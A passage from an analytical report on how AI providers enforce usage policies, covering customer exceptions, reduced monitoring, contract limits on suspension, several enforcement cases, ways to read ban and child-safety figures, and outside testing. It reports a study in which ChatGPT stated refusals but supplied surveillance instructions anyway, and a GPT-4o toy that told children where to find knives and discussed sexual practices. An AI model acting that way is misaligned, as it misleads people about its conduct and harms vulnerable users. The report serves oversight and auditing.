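OpenAI and Anthropic both say they may make exceptions, but their policies don't name the customers who have them. Klyman found a similar gap in 2024 for cloud companies and other firms that distribute models. Their custom contracts often contained use restrictions, but it was unclear how far these changed the published policy. So an outsider who sees a customer doing something the public policy forbids can't tell whether the provider is ignoring a violation or has allowed the use.

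Large customers may also ask for models that refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the US military had sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept sued to obtain. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed version of the $200 million contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). The records are good evidence of what the military wanted, but weak evidence of what OpenAI provided. Even if OpenAI had provided a model that rarely refused, that would not have meant it had loosened its usage policy.

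### Reduced monitoring

Microsoft publishes its conditions for reduced monitoring on its Azure cloud. Any customer can adjust how sensitive the content filters are, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring. Microsoft's *Limited access* restricts these changes to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and that meet further requirements. Some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

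Companies usually assign account teams to their bigger customers, so requiring one probably favours those customers. The requirement may also have a safety purpose, because an account team knows who the customer is and what it does. An auditor could test whether size affects approval by comparing applications from organisations with equally sensitive data. If Microsoft rejected a small clinic and approved a large retailer with less need for confidentiality, that would also make revenue a more plausible explanation than safety.

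The privacy reasons for these terms are real. Microsoft says some customers process highly confidential data, or don't have the right to let Microsoft store it and have people review it. A hospital or law firm could be in that position. Deleting data also prevents it from being stolen or obtained through a court later. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention.

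Reduced monitoring also makes violations harder to find. Microsoft acknowledges that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. Under zero data retention, the usual automated checks score each request separately.

Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to someone working on a harmful project. The account sends five requests, each five times as likely to come from a violator as from an innocent user. Any one of these requests alone raises the probability of a violation to only 0.5%. If each is independent evidence, all five together raise it to 76%. That exceeds the 50% ban threshold from the earlier example, but a provider would see this only by scoring the full record instead of each request separately.

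The provider can apply the same ban threshold to every customer and still be much more lenient with those it monitors less. An auditor who compares only detected cases will miss this leniency, because the provider rarely detects violations by customers it monitors lightly.

Providers can refuse these terms when they consider the risk too high, as Anthropic did at first for its strongest models. A provider that agrees to them should be able to show that it considered what detection it would lose and what it would get in return, such as the customer's own monitoring or a narrower set of permitted uses.

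### Limits on suspension

A provider may also agree to give a customer time before acting against it, as Microsoft usually does on Azure except in severe or recurring cases. The delay protects a business customer's innocent users from suddenly losing service, but it also lets a violation continue longer than if Microsoft suspended the customer first and heard the appeal afterwards.

A contract that penalises the provider for suspending the service has a stronger effect. If *K* is the penalty, a ban costs the provider R + K instead of R, and the ban threshold becomes

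(R + K + F) / (L + F)

With the original values of $100 for R, $50 for F and $250 for L, a penalty of $100 raises the threshold from 50% to 83%. At $150 or more, the provider never gains by banning the customer, even if it is certain of the violation. The penalty only moves money from the provider to the customer, so the public's preferred threshold, with $700 of outside harm, would still be about 15%.

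In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The contract reportedly bars them from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if they conclude that it has broken their terms of service. The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported this in October 2025, citing Israeli finance ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract. According to their report, restricting access would expose the companies to financial penalties and legal action. Israel could use any service it wanted as long as it didn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

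Israeli officials reportedly feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would pressure the companies into cutting Israel off. A government that runs essential services on a foreign company's computers has a legitimate reason to want protection from suddenly losing access. But the reported terms make no exception for serious and proven violations, even though a guarantee against arbitrary withdrawal could still allow suspension in those cases, perhaps after a period of notice.

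Google told the reporters that it had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed. It has also said the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, in response to a separate allegation that the contract required them to signal secretly when a foreign court obtained Israeli data. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless. It declined to disclose the contract's terms, which it said were confidential.

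Google's statement about its policy and the reported ban on suspension could both be accurate. A usage policy can formally apply to a customer even if the contract removes the provider's main means of enforcing it. An auditor should therefore ask both which policy applies and which sanctions the provider may still impose.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft withdrew services from part of the Israeli military in 2025, after journalists described how the military was using them. On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said at the time that Microsoft was not working with it to store or process data.

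Microsoft opened a review with an outside law firm nine days after the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

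Microsoft completed an earlier review in May and said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft products to harm people in Gaza. That review dealt with a different allegation, so it doesn't show that Microsoft overlooked the phone recordings. But a second review succeeded only after the press had supplied details of the unit and the storage, which suggests that Microsoft's ordinary enforcement either didn't check for this kind of use or couldn't detect it.

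According to Smith, Microsoft reviewed its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff, and did not read the customer's content. A provider can therefore do some investigation while keeping a promise not to read a customer's data. It still knows how much storage the customer buys, which services the customer uses and what the provider's engineers helped to build.

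The case also shows that a provider can limit its losses from enforcement. Microsoft gave up less revenue and disrupted fewer legitimate uses by closing particular subscriptions than it would have by ending the whole relationship. Both R and F in the ban threshold are therefore smaller for a partial suspension. The public benefit may have been smaller too, since the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to The Guardian.

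### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was about what the rules should say, and it shows how much pressure a large customer can put on them. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department's version of the usage policy, though looser than the commercial one, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

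The department had agreed to those two bans in a contract, but Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing them. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the department was running it. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

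The department held that the military should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later wrote that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such restriction beyond the usage policy. Michael's claim rested on a meeting at which Anthropic had reportedly said that the department could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Even so, a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a supplier during an operation.

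Anthropic did not give way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A provider that resists a powerful customer can therefore lose much more than the revenue from that customer. R in the ban threshold has to include the other business that the customer can take away.

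The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, saying "we are very close here". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority said the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

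Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If Henderson is right about the effect of the ruling, a provider that sells to the US military is safer if it can't enforce its rules.

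Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling remained in effect after the September decision. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was preparing to replace Anthropic in all its classified AI work by October.

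This case suggests that money does not always decide what a provider will permit, since Anthropic kept two restrictions at great expense. It may have expected some benefit from refusing, such as the trust of other customers and its own staff, but it could hardly have counted on gaining more than it stood to lose. It is less clear why Anthropic was willing to drop most of the other restrictions. Some may never have made sense for a military customer, and Anthropic may have given up others because the contract was valuable. To tell which were which, an auditor would need Anthropic's recorded reasons for each change.

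### OpenAI's competing agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". Two of these closely match the bans Anthropic had refused to drop.

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects those limits better than a usage policy alone. The company runs the models in the cloud, keeps full control of its safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. This is a serious argument, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its bans. A provider that runs the model itself can at least block some requests, or withdraw the model if the customer misuses it.

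Critics doubt that the contract secures the limits OpenAI describes. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the company's claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best". The contract language OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

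Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have opposite weaknesses. Anthropic had broad bans but no way to check compliance, while OpenAI has more technical control but narrower contractual grounds for using it. Which arrangement prevents more prohibited use depends on facts neither company has disclosed, such as what OpenAI's cleared staff can see and whether they can stop an operation they believe crosses a red line.

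These events also show how competition weakens a provider's bargaining position. Hegseth could threaten to replace Anthropic because other companies were willing to sell to the department. If every leading provider had insisted on the same terms, the department would have had to accept those terms, do without the models, or use legal powers to compel a company to supply them. Hegseth also threatened to use such powers.

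### A small customer

OpenAI acted much faster against FoloToy, a small company whose talking teddy bear, Kumma, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that Kumma had told PIRG's testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual practices in detail. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit.

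FoloToy put Kumma back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. Kumma's settings again offered OpenAI models, including the newer GPT-5.1, which implies that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. OpenAI's short statement about the suspension didn't explain what FoloToy would have to change to regain access.

OpenAI took days and Microsoft took seven weeks, but the difference is poor evidence that small customers get harsher treatment. The two companies have different rules and different customers. PIRG had published conversations that anyone could try to reproduce with a $99 toy, while Microsoft had to investigate a confidential military system. FoloToy's quick return also suggests that OpenAI was not especially severe with it. A useful test would compare FoloToy with a much larger OpenAI customer whose product gave children similar answers.

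Neither company seems to have found the problem by itself. OpenAI had been supplying a model for Kumma, a children's toy, and an hour or two of ordinary testing might have revealed what the toy would say. If a provider acts only after publicity, its speed is evidence of how it responds to embarrassment, so auditors should analyse such cases separately from those the provider detected itself.

### Comparing customers fairly

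An auditor should start with the provider's full list of suspected violations, because a list of suspended accounts would leave out the customers that the provider let off. For each case, the auditor records the rule at issue, the severity of the harm and the evidence available at the time, such as a classifier score, a reviewer's finding or an outside complaint. The auditor also records the customer's earlier violations per million requests, so that large customers don't look worse merely because they send more requests.

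The auditor can then compare similar cases across revenue bands. Revenue should include the value of any contract under negotiation, because a provider may be most lenient with a customer that is about to sign. In this invented example, large accounts are those that bring in more than $1 million a year.

| Strength of evidence | Small accounts suspended | Large accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 640 of 800 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
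| Weak | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All cases | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The overall gap of 50 percentage points greatly overstates the leniency. Most of the cases against large accounts rest on weak evidence, so the provider would have suspended only 24 of the 100 large accounts even if it had treated them exactly like small ones. Differences in evidence explain 42 points of the gap. The remaining 8 points come entirely from the cases with strong evidence, where the provider suspended 8 large accounts instead of the expected 16. A result that low would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times.

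Real samples of large customers will often be smaller. If the provider suspended the customer in 2 of only 5 strong cases, chance alone would produce two or fewer suspensions about 6% of the time. With so few cases, the auditor learns more by reading each file to find out who made the decision and what they wrote about the customer's revenue.

Average time to suspension can also mislead, because it leaves out customers the provider never suspends. If a provider suspends 2 large customers after 5 days and never acts against 8 others, its average is 5 days, which looks prompt. A better measure is the share of cases in each revenue band in which the provider acted within, say, 7 and 30 days. These periods should start when the provider first received the evidence, since a slow review is one way a valuable customer can benefit.

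A lower suspension rate for large accounts can be defensible if the provider used another effective sanction, such as making the customer remove one abusive user or switching off one feature. The auditor should check whether the violations stopped. For reinstatements, the auditor should check whether the provider retested the product before restoring access and whether it demanded the same changes from large and small customers.

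Some customers who seem to have been treated leniently will turn out to have had permission. For each apparent violation that went unpunished, the auditor should look for a written exception that covered that particular use and was in force on that day. If the exception was lawful and the provider had disclosed that it grants exceptions of that kind, the provider was applying its rules, whether or not those rules are good. If the exception contradicts the provider's public statements, the customer still broke no rule, but the provider misled the public about its rules.

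If the provider had good evidence of a violation and had not granted an exception, it chose not to enforce its own rule. An approval dated after the provider discovered the violation should be counted the same way, unless the provider can show that it would have given a small customer the same permission.

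## Reading a provider's enforcement figures

Journalists, researchers and many regulators have to rely on a provider's enforcement report, which gives totals such as banned accounts, successful appeals and reports to the authorities. Unlike an auditor with access to the provider's case files, they can't compare individual customers. The totals also leave out violators the provider missed.

Suppose one provider bans 1 million of the 2 million accounts that broke its rules in a year, and another bans 2 million of the 20 million that broke its own. The second provider reports twice as many bans, but its catch rate, the share of violators it finds, is only 10%, compared with 50% for the first.

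If a provider bans everyone it catches, then

bans = accounts × prevalence × catch rate

Prevalence is the share of accounts that break the rules, including those the provider missed. If both providers have 100 million accounts, prevalence is 2% at the first and 20% at the second. A reader who knows only the number of bans can't work out the prevalence or the catch rate. A fall in bans is also ambiguous, because the provider may have stopped looking or the violators may have given up.

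### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

OpenAI's transparency page gives no worldwide total of banned accounts. Anthropic has published one for each half-year since late 2024, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The latest edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), covers the first half of 2026. The last three columns of the table are calculated from figures in this and earlier editions.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
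|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 37 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. It may have had more users, faced more fraud, blocked more people in countries where it doesn't offer its services, or become better at detecting violations.

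Growth probably explains much of the rise in bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives revenue figures from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. They imply revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If revenue rose every quarter, revenue in the first half of 2026 was between 2.7 and 5.9 times that of the second half of 2025. Bans rose by more than that, but revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, since free users pay nothing and some customers spend far more than they used to.

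Fraud can inflate the total number of bans because the total counts accounts rather than people. Someone who uses a script to open 10,000 accounts can add 10,000 bans, and each counts as much as a ban on a person who had run scams for a year.

Regional blocks are harder to assess. In its report for the first half of 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In the next edition, it added violations of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. The wording then stayed the same, so there is no sign that a new definition caused the jump in 2026. But Anthropic could have enforced the regional rule much harder under the same wording. Banning someone for connecting from an unsupported country does little for the victims of scams.

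If Anthropic's detection improved while the number of violators stayed the same, it now catches a much larger share of them. If the number of violators rose tenfold, its catch rate fell by about a fifth, even though it banned nearly eight times as many accounts. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by breaking down the 11.4 million banned accounts by reason and publishing the number of active accounts in each period.

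### The revenue from customers who broke the rules

In its share-sale filing, Anthropic estimated that customers whose use violated its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, so the estimate amounts to about $1.7–2.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the figure covers money Anthropic earned before it limited or ended the customers' access. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth.

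This is unusually direct evidence of the incentive to under-enforce, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic acted on it. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might hurt the business. Anthropic also told investors that it had expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September. It expects the share of revenue from such customers to shrink.

The estimate also covers only the customers Anthropic identified, and the company says it may change as monitoring improves. A higher figure next year could therefore reflect better detection. The estimate measures revenue from customers who broke a rule, not just revenue from the violations, so it may include payments for legitimate work. Some of the violations may have harmed mainly Anthropic, for instance by breaching its commercial terms. Meta's projection that 10.1% of its revenue would come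 from ads for scams and banned goods measured something different, so the two percentages don't show which company depended more on violations.

Even so, the estimate shows why a ban total is weak evidence that a provider bans its most valuable violators. If all of this revenue had come from the 11.4 million accounts banned by June, they would have paid an average of no more than about $200 each. Many of them probably paid nothing, so most of the money probably came from a much smaller group of customers. Anthropic could have spared the 1,000 most valuable violators and reduced its ban total by less than 0.01%.

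Anthropic's board has a particular reason to ask about the harm these customers did. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). To do that, the directors would need an estimate of the harm to people outside the company as well as the 5–7% figure.

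### The objection that providers ban too many people

Many users think the real problem is over-enforcement. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, described an outcry among developers who depend on Claude for their work. It accused Anthropic of being willing to ban any number of innocent people rather than miss one violator, and called the appeals process close to useless because about nine in ten appeals failed.

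The failure rate of appeals alone doesn't show that Anthropic treated people unfairly. Scammers can appeal too, so most appeals should fail if most bans are correct. But they would also fail if reviewers upheld every ban without looking. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine a sample of the rejected appeals to tell which is happening. Anthropic may also have banned some of the people complaining from mainland China because Claude isn't officially available there, even if they did nothing harmful.

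The appeals data leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the total. If one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and won, the true number was 420,000, or 3.7%. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans, the true number was about 1.2 million. That figure is probably too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than scammers do. But some innocent users may not know they can appeal, and reviewers may reject valid appeals.

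The change over time supports the objection better than the failure rate does. Successful appeals rose from 3.3% to 10.6% of all appeals, and reversals per 10,000 bans tripled. The published totals don't show why. Anthropic may have lowered its ban threshold or introduced a new kind of automated ban that is wrong more often. It may also have become more willing to admit errors, which would be an improvement for users.

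A provider can ban innocent users and still under-enforce its policies. Both errors may have a common cause. If regulators and journalists treat a high ban total as a sign of diligence, a provider can please them by lowering the threshold for banning free accounts, which loses it little revenue, without acting against its most valuable customers. The extra bans would harm more innocent users and hardly improve protection for outsiders.

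### Child-safety reports

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how many reports of suspected child sexual abuse material they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 and OpenAI sent 126,597, more than eight times as many. The difference does not show that OpenAI has a worse problem or that it looks harder.

The number of reports depends first on how much people use each service. Neither company publishes how many images it checked. If OpenAI checked four times as many as Anthropic, it reported about twice as many per image, but if it checked 16 times as many, it reported about half as many per image. Even a rate per image would reflect both how common abuse is and how well the company detects it.

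The companies' products also differ. Anthropic says it searches for abusive material that people upload to its services. OpenAI also offers image and video generators, which people can use to create such material as well as upload it. US law doesn't require companies to search for this material, so a company that searched less carefully would send fewer reports and might appear to have less abuse on its service.

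Anthropic's breakdown is more informative than its total. About 84% of its reports (12,614) came from hash-matching, which finds only known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for detecting new material, and 193 concerned other abuse, such as grooming or trafficking. These three groups fall 254 short of the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Hash-matching alone would have missed the classifier's 2,018 cases, which are the most likely to involve images investigators had never seen.

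Anthropic's own figures are also difficult to compare over time. It counted 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then switched to counting reports, of which there were 15,079. A single report can contain several files, so the higher number doesn't mean that the amount of material tripled. OpenAI gives both measures. Its 126,597 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, so some reports evidently contained no file.

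### OpenAI's report under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which the European Commission accuses Meta of breaching, has produced more detailed figures by requiring companies to complete standard spreadsheets about their moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company filled them in, which matters as much as the numbers.

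OpenAI may take several actions over one piece of content, and it counts each separately. It also records warnings under the heading for service suspensions. Suppose it removes 100 GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish in a catalogue), closes the accounts of the 100 people who made them, and sends warnings to 900 other users. The spreadsheets would show 1,100 actions, including 900 suspensions, although none of those 900 users lost access. A journalist who compared the 900 with another company's suspensions could be badly misled.

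OpenAI's method for reporting response times can hide slow responses. To get the median time for a broad category of violation, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians, without weighting them by number of reports. If three subcategories have medians of 1, 2 and 300 hours, the published median is 2 hours, even if 90% of all reports fall in the slowest one. The method can also make a fast company look slow. Judging response times therefore requires the median and the number of reports for each subcategory.

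OpenAI classifies complaints by what the person complaining alleged, and its reviewers sometimes find a different violation or none, so the count of fraud complaints doesn't show how much fraud occurred. OpenAI received no legal orders from EU governments in 2025 to remove illegal content or provide information. That figure reflects how little governments used this power over OpenAI, so it doesn't measure how much illegal material there was.

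The standard form doesn't make companies' figures comparable either. OpenAI's report covers all of 2025 and includes ChatGPT, its search feature, the GPT catalogue, a developer forum and the Sora video generator, but it does not list the programming interface that business customers build on. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) starts in May 2025 and covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers subject to the law. It also includes web addresses that an outside search company blocks at Anthropic's direction. OpenAI cautions that differences in services and legal duties may prevent direct comparison. The European figures are most useful for following one company over time, provided its products and methods stay the same.

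### Threat reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has published several reports on people it caught misusing Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, influence campaigns, scams, weapons development, biological misuse and the copying of its models. These reports are useful to other companies and the police because they describe how violators work.

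The cases a provider publishes can't show how common violations are. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Ordinary romance scams may hurt far more people, but they are unlikely to be included. If a report contained ten hacking cases and two scams, a reader couldn't infer that hacking was five times as common, because the selection would reflect what the investigators found interesting.

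The selection of cases also makes enforcement look complete. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case it describes, so the catch rate among published cases is 100%. A provider that missed nearly all other misuse would have the same rate if it too published only the cases it disrupted.

Anthropic adds that only one case, which involved copying, used its Fable or Mythos-class models. The safeguards on those models may have deterred violators, but most violators may instead have lacked access to the models or not been caught yet. An investigator can learn more from a threat report by asking when the activity in each case began, when the first warning appeared, and when the provider acted. If a classifier flagged an operation in its first week but the operation ran for six months, the provider's success in stopping it looks less impressive.

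### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies wrote their own disclosures, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores, and responding raised a company's score by almost 10 points on average.

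Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Companies have become less open in some respects, since several withdrew information they had given before. But the fall exaggerates the change, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 stayed the same. The researchers also made several indicators stricter, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

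The 2025 average also fell because the index covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored poorly. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores and two had higher ones. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5.

Only two of the 100 indicators directly concern the enforcement of usage policies. One covers the developer's enforcement methods, and the other covers whether it discloses enforcement statistics. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a company's enforcement from its total score. IBM, for example, could have lost both points and still come first by a wide margin.

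OpenAI did no better than Anthropic on these two indicators. Wan and colleagues report only two areas where OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not: rewards for finding flaws in the company's AI and the retention of user data. That fits with Anthropic's publication of ban totals, but it compares what the companies disclose, not how well they enforce their policies. A company could earn the point for statistics while catching very few violators. The 2025 edition, still the latest, also replaced earlier indicators on whether developers explain their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so it is less useful than earlier editions for studying wrongful bans.

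### Figures that would answer the question

A better enforcement report would start with the prevalence of violations, which a provider can estimate by having people review a random sample of use. The provider could then divide the number of violations it caught by the estimated total to get its catch rate. The report would also give the time from the first warning to action, and break down all these results by rule and customer type.

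| Rule and type of customer | Accounts in violation | Accounts caught | Catch rate | Median time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, individual users | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% | 2 days |
| Fraud, business customers | 400 | 60 | 15% | 40 days |
| Copying the model, business customers | 100 | 80 | 80% | 3 days |
| All cases | 50,500 | 30,140 | 60% | 2 days |

The full table shows that the provider catches few of the business customers who commit fraud and takes 40 days to act against those it does catch. It is far more effective against business customers who copy its model. If the provider published only the last row, readers would miss this difference and think it was doing reasonably well. Copying may be easier to detect, so the difference doesn't prove a commercial motive, but it points to a specific group of cases that an investigator could examine.

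The report would also need an estimate of wrongful bans that doesn't depend on appeals. The provider could have new reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones. The report should also state how much of its business customers' traffic the provider can monitor. If the provider monitors half the traffic and catches 60% of the violations there, it catches about 30% of business customers' violations, assuming violations are equally common in the other half. The true rate could be lower, because violators may choose a service with zero data retention to avoid detection.

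Providers have a reasonable objection to publishing everything. Revealing that they catch only 15% of a certain kind of fraud could attract more of it, and detailed figures on rare offences might identify particular customers. They could publish broad categories and give the rest confidentially to a regulator or auditor, as some laws already allow. Neither concern applies to the number of active accounts or a breakdown of bans by broad reason, and either would make the 11.4 million figure much easier to interpret.

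## Testing and auditing enforcement

Even a detailed enforcement report relies on the provider's own counts, and the provider has a financial reason to make them look good. Outsiders can check some of the report's claims by using the product. An auditor with access to the provider's records can estimate how many violations the provider missed, but that estimate is worth little if the provider decides what the auditor examines or can replace an auditor who reports bad news.

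### Tests from outside

The simplest outside test is to open an account, break a rule in a harmless way and see what happens. A tester might ask for scam messages addressed to an invented victim, then record whether the model complied and whether, and how quickly, the provider closed the account. The model's answer and the provider's sanction should be recorded separately, because one is poor evidence of the other.

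In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT through its public website between March and May 2026 and reviewed every reply by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the requests. Some replies stated a refusal but supplied instructions or working code anyway, so counting only refusals would have overstated the safeguards' effectiveness.

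Hussain warns that the 60% rate describes only these requests, which were not a representative sample of what people ask. Some, such as a request for a face-recognition system covering several cameras, could come from an engineer doing lawful work. The study did not test whether OpenAI would ban a user who kept making such requests.

Tests of sanctions have similar limits. Suppose a tester opens 20 accounts, uses each to write the same scam messages, and still has all 20 a month later. The provider is clearly failing to enforce its fraud rule on accounts like these, but it could still be banning as many as one in seven of them. Real scammers may also behave differently from the tester, so the test can't show what share of all fraud the provider catches.

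Outside tests are better suited to comparisons. A tester can run the same script from a free account and an expensive one, or from two countries, and check whether the provider responds differently. These comparisons are a cheap way to look for two of the patterns a commercial motive would produce, although no tester can imitate a customer that spends millions of dollars a year.

When a provider promises a fix, the tester should repeat the original test and add new examples of the same violation. If the safeguards failed on 18 of 20 requests before the fix, and afterward fail on 2 of those 20 but on 15 of 20 new ones, the provider has mostly blocked the examples it had read about. The test is also worth repeating some months later, since Wired still found sexual deepfakes on Grok's website five months after X and xAI had announced restrictions.

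Testers can also report real violations and track what happens to each report. Reuters did something similar with an internal Meta bulletin that named each week's "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. According to the articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, two of five accounts named in one bulletin were still live more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked. Five accounts are too few for a reliable failure rate, but Meta's own bulletin had already named the two that stayed live.

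Testing carries legal risks, because testing a ban on fraud or harassment usually means breaking it. The provider can close the tester's accounts and may be able to sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted, over its research into hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and X appealed. Even a lawsuit that fails can take up a lot of a small organisation's time and money.

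With a safe-harbour term, a provider reduces this risk by promising not to sue people who test its product in good faith and follow certain conditions, such as harming no real person. In a stronger version, the provider also promises not to close their accounts, since a tester who loses access can't repeat the test. Companies often make such promises to people who look for security flaws, but a promise limited to security wouldn't protect someone checking whether the provider bans scammers. A provider also can't excuse a crime, so no safe harbour would let an outsider generate sexual images of children to see whether a filter works.

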